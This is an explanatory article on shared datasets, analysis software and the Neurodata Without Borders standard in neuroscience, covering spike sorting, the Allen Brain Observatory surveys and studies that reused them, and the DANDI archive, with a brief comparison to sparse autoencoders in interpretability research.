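# Shared datasets, analysis software and data standards in neuroscience, and their counterparts in interpretability research

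## Background: neural recordings, model activations and shared research tools

Neuroscientists learn much of what they know about the working brain by recording the electrical pulses of single nerve cells, mostly in mice, rats and monkeys. For decades each laboratory made its own recordings, wrote its own programs to analyse them, and kept both to itself. Some groups now release large surveys of brain activity for anyone to analyse, others maintain analysis programs that outsiders run on their own recordings, and a common file format has come into use. A younger field, mechanistic interpretability, studies what goes on inside artificial neural networks such as the language models behind chatbots. Its researchers have also begun to release shared tools.

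### What a probe in the brain measures

A neuron signals with a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond. To detect spikes, an experimenter lowers an electrode into the brain, with its tip in the space between cells. Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga (2015) explain in *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* that the voltage there reflects currents flowing through the surrounding medium, so it mixes the activity of all the cells nearby. The slow fluctuations in this voltage come from the inputs to neighbouring neurons. Filtering them out leaves the fast part of the signal, which contains the spikes of a few cells near the tip and a background from cells further away.

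The voltage trace doesn't show which cell fired each spike, so researchers have to infer this from the spike's shape. At a given electrode, one neuron's spikes tend to look alike, because their shape depends on the cell's branches and ion channels and on its distance and orientation relative to the electrode. Spike sorting means working out from the voltage when spikes occurred and which neuron fired each one. In the classic procedure that Rey and colleagues describe, a program filters the signal and marks a candidate spike wherever the voltage crosses a threshold, typically three to five times the estimated noise. It cuts out the two or three milliseconds around each crossing, reduces each snippet to a few numbers describing its shape, and sorts snippets with similar numbers into groups called units.

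A unit may contain spikes from more than one neuron. A neuron cannot fire again immediately after a spike, so a unit with spikes less than about 2.5 milliseconds apart probably mixes several cells. In the human hippocampus, a region involved in memory, for example, adjacent neurons respond to unrelated concepts, so a sorter that merges two of them produces what appears to be a single cell that responds to both. A sorter can also miss a neuron that fires rarely, because its spikes are lost among those of a busier neighbour.

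Denser probes make spike sorting easier in some ways and harder in others. A Neuropixels probe, a silicon shank now common in mouse work, has hundreds of recording channels. *A spike sorting toolbox for up to thousands of electrodes* points out that when recording sites are only tens of microns apart, one neuron's spike appears on several of them in a characteristic pattern, which gives a sorter more information. But each site also picks up many neurons, and the volume of data grows beyond what anyone can inspect by eye. According to a count cited by Rey and colleagues, the number of neurons recorded at once has doubled about every seven years since the 1950s.

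### How calcium imaging differs

Two-photon calcium imaging also records individual neurons, but with light. Calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes. Experimenters give the neurons a protein that glows when it binds calcium, then film the tissue through a microscope. The raw data are images that show where each neuron is, so researchers don't have to sort spikes by shape. Software still has to outline the cells, subtract stray light from their surroundings and estimate activity from brightness. The glow is an indirect measure of spiking, and it rises and fades far more slowly than a spike, so it shows spike timing only roughly.

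Imaging, however, lets researchers know which type of cell they are recording, because breeders can produce mice in which only one type of neuron carries the protein. The Allen Institute, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, surveyed the same six areas of mouse visual cortex with both methods. De Vries, Siegle and colleagues (2023) report in *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* that the probes also reached deeper brain regions but largely lost the information about cell type. They also warn that a naive comparison of the two surveys shows substantial discrepancies in how the neurons seem to behave. Reconciling these discrepancies requires accounting for the biases of each technique and for the steps used to process the data. Anyone who downloads such data without knowing how the experimenters produced them can easily mistake an effect of the instrument for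 a property of the brain.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It turns its input into numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce an output. The numbers at each layer are the model's activations. Anyone who has the model's files can record every activation exactly and rerun the same input as often as they like, which no neuroscientist has been able to do with a brain.

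Mixing is also a problem in artificial networks. Early researchers studied artificial neurons one at a time and found them "polysemantic", meaning that a single neuron responds to several different kinds of thing. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* and conclude that a network's other built-in parts are no better as units of explanation. Attention heads, the components that move information between words, are also polysemantic, and some representations seem to spread over several layers. A researcher can therefore have a complete recording of a network's activations without knowing which meaningful parts to divide it into.

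A sparse autoencoder is one attempt to find them. It is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on the first network's activations. It learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few items from a long list. The list is also learned, and training favours lists that reproduce the activations accurately while using few items at a time. The finished list is called a dictionary, and each entry, a fixed pattern across the activations, is called a feature. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "legal language" or "names of cities".

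A sparse autoencoder therefore does for activations roughly what a spike sorter does for voltages. Both take a mixture of signals and return a short account of which sources were active and when. Spike sorting can be checked against ground truth, an answer known independently of the method under test, because an experimenter can, with enough effort, put a second electrode inside a cell and record whether it fired. Nobody has an equivalent check for the features of a real language model, and Sharkey and colleagues list the lack of solid theoretical foundations for current decomposition methods among the field's open problems.

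### What counts as building on shared work

Shared resources come as data, software and standards, which are agreed rules for how files are laid out and what they must contain. Software is the most plentiful. *Open Data In Neurophysiology* (Gillon, Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 resources that came up at a 2023 symposium, and most are programs for tasks such as sorting spikes, outlining cells in calcium films, tracking an animal's posture or converting files. The categories depend on each other, since a program can read another laboratory's recording only if both follow the same standard or somebody writes code to convert it. A released dictionary from a sparse autoencoder fits these categories badly because it is a file of numbers, like a dataset, but people use it as a tool for analysing a model's activations.

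One piece of work builds on another, in the strict sense, when it uses the earlier product as an input and would have been harder or impossible without it. De Vries and colleagues describe a clear case. An outside group wanted to know why rhythms in the visual cortex are coordinated with rhythms in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye. The group first tested its hypothesis on the Allen Institute's probe recordings, then ran its own experiment, in which it silenced the cortex and found the coordination unchanged. The first step built on shared data, but citing the Allen recordings in a paper that analyses something else would not count, even if the citation were prominent.

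Repeating an idea does not count either. The early habit of interpreting artificial neurons one by one echoed the "neuron doctrine", the principle that the individual neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system. This influence may have mattered a good deal, but no file or program passed from one field to the other.

The definition needs the condition about time because public data save no one time if understanding them takes longer than repeating the experiment. Citation counts can't replace this condition, because researchers cite resources they never open and, as de Vries and colleagues found, also use datasets they never cite.

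Given that standard, there are two questions to answer. What did shared resources let neuroscientists do that separate laboratories could not have done, or could have done only at greater expense? And do the tools that interpretability researchers release work the same way?

### Laboratories before common resources

Under the older way of working, sharing neural recordings took a lot of effort. A recording rig often combines devices of different ages and makers, each with its own clock, sampling rate and way of writing to disk, and every laboratory arranges the resulting files as it sees fit. García Murillo, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *NDI*, estimate that analysing another laboratory's data could require perhaps a month or more of writing conversion software. As a result, they argue, most laboratories wrote their own analysis code and tested it only lightly. Borthwick's *Breaking Down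 the Data Barriers in Neuroscience* reports a lower estimate from Karel Svoboda, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus in Virginia, who said it takes at least a full week to make a dataset understandable to one collaborator. Both figures are rules of thumb from people promoting a remedy, but even a week adds up quickly if the work starts afresh with each new collaborator.

Much of that effort goes into metadata, the information needed to interpret the recordings. The Kavli Foundation's *Prominent U.S. Research Institutions Announce Collaboration Toward Sharing and Standardizing Neuroscience Data* (2014) gives several examples, including how the experimenters recorded the activity, what the animal was doing at particular times, and its species, sex and age. A list of spike times is of little use to someone who does not know when the picture appeared on the screen. Laboratories often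 kept such facts in notebooks or in someone's memory, so they could lose the metadata for their own recordings. Svoboda told Borthwick that a departing postdoc had just left behind a stack of notebooks with about 300 Post-it notes and a couple of stacks of hard drives.

Sorting was largely manual. In *On the Variability of Manual Spike Sorting*, Wood, Black and colleagues (2004) measured how much the results varied. They asked five experienced sorters from one laboratory to sort the same 20 channels, recorded from the motor cortex of two monkeys. One found 18 units and another 35. The number of spikes ranged from about 51,000 to about 202,000. All five agreed on the number of units in a channel only a quarter of the time, mostly when the channel was silent or its spikes were unmistakable. One sorter had sorted the same channels a month earlier, and found 12% more neurons but 8% fewer spikes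 the second time.

To measure the sorters' errors as well as their disagreement, the team also built five artificial channels, each with a single simulated neuron whose spike times they knew. On these channels, the sorters had an average false-positive rate of 23% (noise taken for spikes) and an average false-negative rate of 30% (real spikes discarded as noise). These rates may not carry over exactly to real channels, because the artificial ones were simplified and modelled on one expert's own sorting. The fourfold spread, however, was measured on real recordings. It means that a laboratory that shared only its sorted spikes was also sharing one person's judgement, which recipients could not revisit without the raw voltages. Gillon and colleagues raise the same worry about present-day archives, where keeping only processed data saves a great deal of storage.

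Raw recordings seldom left the lab that made them. Teeters and Sommer (2009) wrote in *CRCNS.ORG* that the normal way to get them was to contact the experimenters directly. For example, Harris, Henze and colleagues (2000) offered the data from *Accuracy of tetrode spike separation* on request by e-mail, even though it would have been useful to anyone testing a spike sorter. They had recorded neurons from inside and outside the cell at the same time, which supplies ground truth.

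CRCNS, the repository Teeters and Sommer were describing, opened in 2008 as an early step away from this. It is named after an American funding programme, Collaborative Research in Computational Neuroscience, and its founders wanted to give theorists real data on which to test models and algorithms. The first datasets included recordings from the visual cortex of macaques and cats, the auditory system of rats and zebra finches, and the rat hippocampus, as well as human eye movements. The repository grew slowly, from 38 datasets in 2014 to 140 in early 2023, according to Martone's *The past, present and future of neuroscience data sharing* (2024).

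CRCNS let researchers get data without having to write to a stranger and ask for it. The other difficulties of reusing data mostly remained, because CRCNS set no rules for format. According to *Integrated platform and API for electrophysiological data*, the format, annotation and documentation differed for every CRCNS dataset, whereas an older public database, neurodatabase.org, had developed an elaborate format of its own. The lack of rules made it easy for laboratories to contribute, but learning to read one dataset gave users little help with the next.

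## Choosing what to record and release: the Allen Brain Observatory

The Allen Institute decided to make recordings for other people to analyse, whereas the laboratories that gave recordings to CRCNS had made them to answer their own questions. The institute had already produced free atlases of gene activity in the brain and of the connections between brain regions, which Koch (2014) described in *Exploring cortex in a high-throughput manner by building brain observatories*. Koch also announced a ten-year programme that would include "brain observatories" for recording neurons in behaving mice. This led to the Allen Brain Observatory, a set of standardised instruments and procedures at the institute.

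De Vries and colleagues, who helped build the Allen Brain Observatory, call its products survey datasets. They use the term for recordings that a team collects under one strict protocol, without a specific hypothesis and in much larger quantities than in a normal study. They took the idea from fields such as astronomy, where such surveys are common.

Researchers who gather data for one paper pick the animals, brain area and stimuli that best separate the possible answers to one question. In much of the classic work on vision, experimenters even adjusted the stimuli by hand to suit each neuron, usually in one brain area at a time. This is an efficient way to learn which stimuli a given cell responds to most strongly, but a poor basis for comparing areas or testing a theory of the whole visual system, because different neurons are tested with different stimuli. In a survey, researchers test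 every neuron with the same stimuli, including neurons that barely respond to them.

Neural activity is harder to survey than anatomy. The genes a cell uses change slowly, but neurons in an awake animal can respond differently from one moment to the next, even when the animal seems quiet. The institute therefore had to repeat its stimuli many times and record from many mice.

### The two Visual Coding surveys

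In both surveys, which the institute calls Visual Coding, mice watched a screen with their heads held still but were free to run on a disk. They had no task and got no reward.

The institute released the first imaging data in July 2016 and added more three times. The full set covers more than 63,000 neurons in six areas and four layers of the visual cortex, recorded in 14 genetically modified lines of mice. Each line makes certain cells glow, such as the excitatory neurons of a single layer or a class of inhibitory neurons. The choice of lines limited the comparisons later users could make. For example, *Neuron populations across layer 2-6 in the mouse visual cortex* examines how well different layers represent moving stripes, but leaves out three of the six areas for lack of layer 6 data.

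The probe survey followed in October 2019. Experimenters lowered up to six Neuropixels probes into each mouse at once, aiming at the same six areas. More than 40,000 units from over 14 brain regions and four lines of mice passed the quality checks. In three of the lines, one class of inhibitory neuron responded to blue light, so flashes at the end of a session helped identify which units belonged to that class.

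The stimuli included traditional test patterns and natural scenes. Vision researchers have long used gratings, or patterns of parallel stripes, to measure which orientations and speeds a neuron responds to most strongly. According to *Neurons throughout the brain embed robust signatures of their anatomical location*, sessions in the probe survey lasted about three hours, and each mouse saw one of two slightly different sets of stimuli. One set had gratings that drifted in eight directions at five rates, with 15 presentations of each combination. Mice also saw small patches used to find which part of the visual field a neuron responds to, as well as natural images, film clips and a plain grey screen.

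### Raw signals, processed signals or summary tables

The institute then had to decide what form of the recordings to release. The raw signal was the most complete option, and outsiders need it to redo the spike sorting. But one probe session produces about 1.2 terabytes, and de Vries and colleagues judged that few researchers would have the means or inclination to write their own software to process it.

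The other extreme was a summary table, like the grid of cells against genes that researchers often use to share gene activity. A table for the visual cortex could have had a row for each neuron, giving its preferred orientation, its preferred speed and its place in the visual field. Anyone could have opened it in a spreadsheet, and it would have been enough for some users. One outside group, for instance, used the imaging survey to show that neurons near the surface of the cortex prefer more slowly changing patterns than deeper neurons do.

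To make such a table, an analyst averages a neuron's responses to all the presentations of each direction and records the direction with the highest average as the neuron's preference. This discards the order of the presentations, the variation between them, and what other neurons were doing at the time. The table also omits activity between stimuli and has no preference to list for neurons that don't respond to gratings. Outside researchers later needed all of this information. De Vries and colleagues argue that a table limits users to the measures its makers chose. That would defeat much of the purpose of a survey that has no hypothesis of its own.

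The institute released both processed and raw recordings. Each processed file covers one session with one mouse and holds the spike times or brightness traces, the stimulus times, and records of the mouse's running speed and pupil. It also holds intermediate products, such as the outline of each imaged cell and the shape of each unit's spikes across the probe. The institute put the raw films and voltages in public cloud storage for people who develop processing methods. Several groups used the films to test programs that find cells, because some films show only a dozen neurons and others about 400. Another group used raw voltages to compare spike sorters.

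People who use the processed files rely on the institute's judgement about which units to trust. By default, its software leaves out units that have too many spikes impossibly close together in time, seem to be missing many spikes, or are absent for more than a tenth of the session. Many outside users keep these defaults. Shared cut-offs make results easier to compare, but if one removes a real kind of neuron, such as one that is active only occasionally, every study that keeps the defaults will miss it.

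### Download link, code library or web viewer

A download link is easy to provide, but users have to know what the file contains and install software that can read it. A web viewer requires no installation but takes a lot of work to build, and users can run only the analyses its developers thought of. The institute's main solution was the AllenSDK, a Python library. With it, a user can search session descriptions, download the relevant sessions, and extract spike or stimulus times with ready-made commands.

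The imaging survey also came with a web viewer that displayed summary plots for every cell and experiment. The institute stopped providing such viewers because of the development costs and most users' preference for analysing the data in their own software. Some people who only want to look something up probably lost a convenience. But a page of summary plots has much the same limits as a summary table and takes far more work to build.

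The institute released both surveys before publishing its own analyses of them. Laboratories that hold data back usually argue that the people who spent years recording deserve the first chance to publish. Those people may also find mistakes in the data while writing their papers. But the papers can take years, and outsiders can't use the data until they are released. Early release was easier for the Allen Institute than for most university laboratories, because the purpose of the project was to share data. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on one dataset risks much more by releasing it early.

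### Hippocampal recordings that came free

By the end of 2022, outside researchers had produced about a hundred papers and preprints with new analyses of the two surveys. Some of these were not about vision. The hippocampus lies between the visual cortex and the visual part of the thalamus, so a probe that reaches both has to pass through it. The institute's files therefore contained recordings from thousands of hippocampal neurons, although it had not designed the experiments to study the hippocampus.

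*Brain-wide interactions during hippocampal sharp wave ripples* (Nitzan, Swanson and colleagues, 2022) used the Allen recordings to study ripples, which are brief, fast oscillations that occur in the hippocampus when an animal is disengaged from its surroundings. Many neuroscientists think ripples help pass information from the hippocampus to the rest of the brain. Most earlier studies had compared ripples with activity in only one other region. In the Allen recordings, up to six probes crossed the hippocampus at different points along its length and also recorded from the cortex and thalamus.

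The team searched the voltage on each probe for ripples, which are bursts of power between 110 and 250 cycles per second, then lined up the spikes from other brain regions with the peak of each ripple. The data included 347,525 ripples and 36,516 units from 50 mice. Most ripples appeared on all the probes at once, though small ones tended to stay local. Firing in the visual cortex, thalamus and midbrain dropped after the largest ripples. Activity in the visual cortex and thalamus became more closely related while gratings were on the screen. During ripples, activity in each of these two regions became more closely related to activity in the hippocampus, but not to activity in the other.

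The analysis depended on the voltage signal, because spike times alone don't show ripples directly. It also had gaps because the survey was designed for another purpose. No probe reached the lowest third of the hippocampus, and Nitzan and colleagues warn that their results may not hold there. The mice stayed awake, so the recordings could not show what happens during ripples in sleep.

Hippocampal neurons in rodents are best known for firing when the animal is in a particular place, and most experiments on them involve an animal moving around. *Mega-scale movie-fields in the mouse visuo-hippocampal network* (Purandare and Mehta, 2023) analysed sessions in which mice repeatedly saw 30 seconds of Orson Welles's *Touch of Evil*. A third of 10,263 hippocampal neurons fired more during particular segments of the clip, which Purandare and Mehta call movie fields, as did 97% of neurons in the visual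 areas.

Running and changes in alertness can also alter firing, but the shared files included the mouse's speed and pupil size. Purandare and Mehta used these measurements and found that the movie fields remained when they analyzed only periods when the mouse was still, and when they compared periods of high and low arousal.

The stimulus set also contained the same frames in a fixed but scrambled order. With the number of presentations matched, the share of hippocampal neurons with movie fields fell from 17.8% for the normal film to 4.4% for the scrambled one, close to the 2.3% expected by chance. In the visual areas it fell only from 92.4% to 80.4%. Hippocampal neurons therefore seem to respond to a continuous sequence more than to individual pictures. Purandare and Mehta suggest that this is related to episodic memory, but the mice had no task that would show whether they remembered the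 film. A table of responses to gratings would not have shown the effect, because hippocampal neurons in this survey did not encode gratings.

### A long trace of a brief stimulus

Neurons in the visual cortex respond less to a stimulus they have just encountered, an effect called adaptation. Earlier experiments had found that adaptation to a single brief image rarely lasted beyond a few hundred milliseconds. Fritsche, Solomon and de Lange (2023), in *Brief stimuli cast a persistent long-term trace in visual cortex*, used the probe survey to look for longer effects in 2,365 neurons from 32 mice.

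They could do so because the institute had shown the drifting gratings in random order. Each grating lasted two seconds, with a second of grey screen after it. For any grating, the team could check whether the grating one, two or ten presentations earlier had the same orientation or a perpendicular one. They divided a neuron's firing rate when the orientations matched by its rate when they were perpendicular. A ratio below 1 means the neuron still responds less because of the earlier match.

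In the primary visual cortex, the ratio for the immediately preceding grating was 0.83, a 17% reduction. The effect remained detectable for gratings up to eight presentations back, which the mouse had last seen 22 seconds earlier. Fritsche and colleagues found that two fading effects together described the results well. If n is the number of presentations back, the fitted ratio is

r(n) = 1 − 0.140·e^(−(n−1)/0.85) − 0.0345·e^(−(n−1)/6.82)

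The term with 0.140 describes a strong effect that largely disappears after a presentation or two. The term with 0.0345 describes a weak effect that takes about seven presentations, or 20 seconds, to fall to roughly a third of its size. For a stimulus eight presentations back, the formula gives a reduction of about 1%. An effect that small is hard to see without hundreds of neurons and hundreds of trials, and the primary visual cortex alone supplied 562 neurons.

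In the visual thalamus, adaptation lasted only one or two presentations, so the longer effect in the cortex probably doesn't originate there. The team also found long-lasting adaptation to stationary gratings shown for a quarter of a second each, although the difference between cortex and thalamus was less clear.

The random order of the gratings made the analysis possible but also limited it. Natural scenes often keep the same orientations for a while, so small effects from many earlier moments might add up. To test this directly, Fritsche and colleagues would have needed long runs of gratings with one orientation. With four orientations in random order, a run of eight has a probability of about 0.006%, so they could expect roughly one in the recordings of all 32 mice. They instead estimated the combined effect of gratings two to eight presentations back by multiplying the separate ratios,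 which gave a 19% reduction. They could check the multiplication only for two gratings in a row, where it roughly held.

### Checking an imaging result within a month

In *High precision coding in visual cortex* (2021), Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues used the probe survey to check their own measurements. They had recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once by calcium imaging to measure how finely the population could distinguish orientations. According to de Vries and colleagues, it could separate gratings less than 0.4 degrees apart, about a hundred times better than mice do in behavioural tests.

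But single neurons in these recordings were very unreliable, and calcium imaging is an indirect measure. To find out how much of the unreliability came from the neurons and how much from the method, the team calculated the correlation between a neuron's responses to a set of gratings and its responses to a repeat of the same set. A correlation of 1 would mean identical responses, and 0 would mean no relationship. The average was 0.11 in their imaging data and 0.12 in the Allen probe recordings, so imaging seemed to have added little noise. The comparison is approximate, since the two groups showed the gratings for different lengths of time, and imaging and probe recordings disagree on some other measures.

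A preprint with this comparison appeared less than a month after the probe survey's release, when the imaging recordings still had about 20,000 neurons each. Making new probe recordings from 32 mice for one control would have taken far longer. The calculation also required responses to individual presentations, which a table of average preferences would not have contained.

### What users found hard

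De Vries and colleagues interviewed eight scientists who had published papers using the surveys. Downloads were slow, and several users struggled to understand how the institute had processed the signals. Some had to learn to run jobs on a computing cluster, or write new code to organise so much data. Several gave up on the AllenSDK and downloaded the files directly, particularly if they worked in Matlab rather than Python. When the institute updated its probe files to a newer version of the common format, older versions of the AllenSDK could no longer read them.

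In most cases, an exchange with scientists at the institute solved the problem. Before public repositories, researchers had to write to experimenters to get data. Users of the surveys already had the data, but sometimes still had to write for help with it. That help depends on the institute keeping people who remember how the recordings were made. One user also had a journal reviewer who doubted that anyone could properly validate data they had not collected.

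Noam Nitzan, who led the ripple study, said the number of possible questions could be overwhelming at first. He first asked how ripples affected different brain areas, and only later thought to compare ripples from different probes. That comparison led to some of his more unexpected findings.

Eight people who succeeded cannot say much about why others gave up or never tried. *Facilitating analysis of open neurophysiology data on the DANDI Archive*, a paper on a public archive of neural recordings, suggests some likely reasons. Many scientists are more used to analysing data that they or their collaborators collected. To use a public dataset, they have to find one that suits their question and trust that it is complete and of good quality.

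### Staff, fixed stimuli and OpenScope

De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys required a large team of scientists, engineers, research associates and project managers, which most academic groups could not assemble. A survey's makers also have to choose the stimuli before they know what outsiders will ask. Fritsche and colleagues could not add runs of identical gratings afterwards, and several of the interviewed users wanted different stimuli in future releases.

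In the institute's later surveys, called Visual Behavior, mice perform a visual task, which they did not do in the original recordings. The institute still chose the task, but its OpenScope programme lets outsiders propose experiments. OpenScope is modelled on shared telescopes, where astronomers apply for observing time instead of building their own observatories.

Scientists anywhere can apply to OpenScope at no cost. According to the Allen Institute's *OpenScope* page, reviewers judge proposals without knowing who wrote them, and institute staff then perform the surgery, train the mice and make the recordings. The applicants analyse the data and are guaranteed first and last authorship. The data become public at least a year after recording ends. This policy is more cautious than the one for the original surveys, which is reasonable because somebody else could publish the applicants' idea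 first.

One OpenScope round supported three projects, according to the Allen Institute's *New OpenScope projects aim to shed light*. One was a study of how hippocampal neurons track moving objects, which deliberately targeted the hippocampus, a region that earlier recordings had included by accident. OpenScope also supplied the probe recordings for *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, a study of how the cortex fills in information missing from an image.

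OpenScope answers the complaint about fixed stimuli well, at least for the few groups whose proposals succeed. It does less to address the need for a large staff. Outsiders can use the institute's team, but three projects a round is very few for a whole field, and the programme depends on a grant from the US National Institutes of Health. The institute held no call for applications in 2025. It said it was working on the programme's next steps, and invited researchers to join a community project on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input.

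Other groups have begun to offer something similar. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of many laboratories with a central team of scientific engineers, invited project proposals by November 2025 and planned to make final decisions in April 2026. It wanted the chosen projects to be ready to start by that summer.

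## Storing recordings in a common format: Neurodata Without Borders

The Allen Institute stored each session of its surveys in Neurodata Without Borders (NWB), a format that lets one program read recordings from many laboratories. An NWB file holds both a recording and its metadata.

### A large table and a small description

Suppose a Neuropixels probe records from 384 channels for an hour, takes 30,000 samples a second from each channel and uses two bytes per sample. The voltages take up

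3,600 seconds × 30,000 samples × 384 channels × 2 bytes = 82,944,000,000 bytes,

or about 83 gigabytes. Despite its size, the recording has a simple structure. It is a table with 108 million rows, one for each moment, and 384 columns, one for each channel. Most ways of recording neurons produce a table like this, with times along one side and places along the other. As Rübel, Tritt and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Neurodata Without Borders ecosystem for neurophysiological data science*, computer scientists have spent decades working out how to store such tables compactly and read them quickly.

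The metadata for the same hour might fill a few kilobytes, but it is much harder to standardise because it differs from one experiment to the next. It has to include the animal's position for a rat in a maze, and the sounds and the position of each electrode on the surface of the brain for an epilepsy patient speaking syllables. Even within one laboratory, people try new equipment and describe their data in different ways.

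A format with a fixed list of fields would soon have no place for the data from some new experiment. But if users can invent all the fields themselves, a program can't locate the electrode positions in an unfamiliar file. Rübel and colleagues, who developed NWB, criticize NIX for this second problem. NIX is a more general format that leaves users to define many of the details of neural recordings, so files from different laboratories can vary in structure and naming, which makes them hard to combine.

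### From a pilot to a second version

The Kavli Foundation started Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) in mid-2014 as a one-year pilot. According to *About NWB*, the first version was based on examples from four laboratories. The partners included the Allen Institute, Karel Svoboda's laboratory at Janelia, and Teeters and Sommer, who ran CRCNS.

The pilot produced a draft standard, but Rübel and colleagues describe version 1 as too narrow in scope, and unreliable because it lacked solid software for reading and writing the files. Engineers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory then worked with neuroscientists to rebuild the format and its software. Version 2 came out in early 2019, and the project has extended it since. Neurodata Without Borders' *Release Notes* (2026) list version 2.10.0, from June 2026.

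### Four layers

In version 2, the engineers separated four things that a file format often mixes together.

The specification language provides four building blocks for writing definitions: groups, which work like folders; datasets, which hold arrays of numbers or text; attributes, which are short facts attached to a group or dataset; and links, which point from one place in a file to another.

The schema is written in this language. It defines each type of neurophysiology data, such as a voltage recording or a video of glowing cells, and lists its required and optional fields.

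The project maintains programming interfaces for Python (PyNWB) and MATLAB (MatNWB), with commands for reading and writing files that follow the schema. Each interface can read files made with the other.

The storage layer determines how groups and datasets are written to disk. NWB mainly uses HDF5, a general format for large scientific data, but also supports Zarr, which is convenient for cloud storage.

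This separation makes both the schema and the storage layer easier to change. If a laboratory builds a new kind of microscope, the developers can add a definition to the schema without changing the storage layer, because the new type still consists of groups, datasets, attributes and links. MatNWB generates its MATLAB commands from the schema, so nobody has to write them by hand. The developers could also add Zarr without revising definitions such as that of a voltage recording, because the definitions don't describe positions in an HDF5 file. A researcher's script can read the same voltages whichever storage format the file uses.

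### How an ElectricalSeries builds on a TimeSeries

The schema defines specialised types by adding to general ones, which programmers call inheritance. TimeSeries, the general type for anything measured repeatedly over time, has fields for the measurements, their unit and the time of each sample. A mouse's running speed could be stored as a plain TimeSeries.

ElectricalSeries, the type for voltages recorded outside cells, inherits all of this, so software that can plot any TimeSeries can also plot an ElectricalSeries, even if its programmer knew nothing about electrodes. ElectricalSeries adds a field called `electrodes`, which points to rows in a table describing each recording site. It also fixes the unit as volts and the order of the data's dimensions, with time first and channels second.

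Researchers can store sample times either as a full list or as a starting time and a sampling rate. For the hour-long recording, a list with eight bytes per entry would add 864 megabytes, whereas the starting time and rate are two numbers. The list is useful when a device drops samples or samples at uneven intervals.

The main fields for the example would look like this:

| Field | Value in the example | What a stranger could not do without it |
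|---|---|---|
| `data` | 108,000,000 × 384 whole numbers | Analyse the voltages at all |
| `starting_time` and `rate` | 0 seconds; 30,000 samples a second | Work out when a spike occurred |
| `conversion` | 0.000002 volts per step | Say how large a spike was |
| `electrodes` | 384 rows with positions and brain regions | Tell which channels were neighbours, or which neurons were in the hippocampus |
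| `filtering` | High-pass filter at 300 Hz | Tell whether a filter had removed the slow rhythms |
| Session start time, identifier and description | Date, time, unique code and a sentence or two | Put an animal's sessions in order or tell them apart |
| Subject | Species, age, sex and genetic line | Choose suitable animals for a comparison |
| Stimulus times | Start and end of each picture | Find out what a neuron responded to |

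Losing the electrode positions would be especially damaging, because spike sorters for dense probes compare neighbouring sites. A stranger who had all 83 gigabytes but didn't know the order of the channels couldn't sort the spikes properly.

Only some of these fields are required. An ElectricalSeries must have `data` and `electrodes`, but Neurodata Without Borders' *pynwb.ecephys module* shows that `conversion` defaults to 1.0. To get volts, a reader multiplies each stored number by `conversion` and adds an offset, which is normally zero. A stored value of 50 in the example should therefore mean 100 microvolts, a plausible size for a spike. If the experimenter forgot to set `conversion`, the file would still be valid, but the same value would mean 50 volts.

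A required field can also contain no useful information. In a MATLAB tutorial from Neurodata Without Borders, the entry for each electrode's brain region is "unknown". That is reasonable in a tutorial, but a real file could have the same entry and pass the same check.

### Adding a new type of data

Laboratories whose data do not fit the schema can write an extension. They start from a template and define a new data type in the same specification language as the core schema, usually by inheriting from an existing type. They then test and document the extension, publish the code through the usual Python package channels, and list it in a public catalogue. The catalogue holds only a description of each extension, so laboratories keep control of their code.

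One extension in the catalogue stores the results of large brain simulations, which divide each model neuron into many compartments and calculate the voltage in each. The extension adds a table of compartments, with their positions and labels, and a type called CompartmentSeries that inherits from TimeSeries and points to that table. Ordinary NWB software can treat the voltages as a TimeSeries, but it needs the extension's code to make full use of the compartments.

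An extension that proves useful to many people can become part of the core standard. Its developers submit a proposal, which NWB's technical board judges against published criteria. A working group of likely users then tests the extension, and anyone can comment before the final decision. The process is slow, but it lets people try an extension on real data before everyone has to support it.

Some extensions have become part of the core standard. A copy of PyNWB's change log kept by Safety, a software-security service, records that version 2.4.0 incorporated an extension for recordings made inside cells. The extension added tables that show which recordings were simultaneous, which formed a sequence, and which were repetitions under the same conditions. Without them, a user would have to reconstruct the experiment's design from a long list of separate traces.

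### An update that broke older software

The separation of layers works well only if existing files follow the schema. The Allen Institute's original files for the probe survey violated NWB rules. The AllenSDK read them with particular versions of PyNWB and of HDMF, the more general library on which PyNWB is built, but newer versions of both libraries had trouble with the files.

In June 2020, the Allen Institute reorganised the files and released version 2.0.0 of the AllenSDK. Its *AllenSDK 2.0 Release* warned that the new version might not read files from before 11 June. Users could download the data again or stay with an older AllenSDK. Older versions could not read the new files, so two collaborators who had installed the software a few months apart might be unable to exchange data from the same survey.

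Allen Institute's *Welcome to the Allen SDK* notes that the new files also included each electrode's location in a standard atlas of the mouse brain. But because of the correction, users had to either go through another slow download or depend on old software. Stricter checks of the files before the first release would probably have saved them most of this trouble.

A smaller problem arose in 2024, when PyNWB began to accept dates without a time of day or a time zone. This made sense for old records with incomplete dates, but it caused problems uploading files to DANDI, the main public archive for NWB data, which relied on the stricter rules. According to the Neurodata Without Borders change log, the developers withdrew the change while they resolved the problem.

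### The DANDI archive

DANDI (Distributed Archives for Neurophysiology Data Integration) accepts recordings of individual neurons only in NWB format, whereas CRCNS accepted almost any format. The BRAIN Initiative, a research programme led by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), provides most of DANDI's funding, and Amazon hosts the public data. Researchers can deposit data for free and add to a dataset over time. Nobody can alter a version once it is published, so other people can cite exactly the data they used.

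The DANDI archive grew from 18 terabytes in 71 datasets to 157 terabytes in 138 while Rübel and colleagues' paper was under review. The average dataset became more than four times larger, which accounts for much of the growth in volume. Iyer, Maxson Jones and colleagues report in *The BRAIN Initiative data-sharing ecosystem* that DANDI had 640 public datasets by June 2024.

Gillon and colleagues put its total size at nearly a petabyte, or a thousand terabytes, in mid-2025. A backup log from DANDI (2025) lists 868 terabytes in 521,262 stored objects on 24 December of that year. This total excludes arrays in Zarr format, which DANDI stores separately and uses for large imaging datasets. Even without them, it equals more than 10,000 uncompressed copies of the hour-long example.

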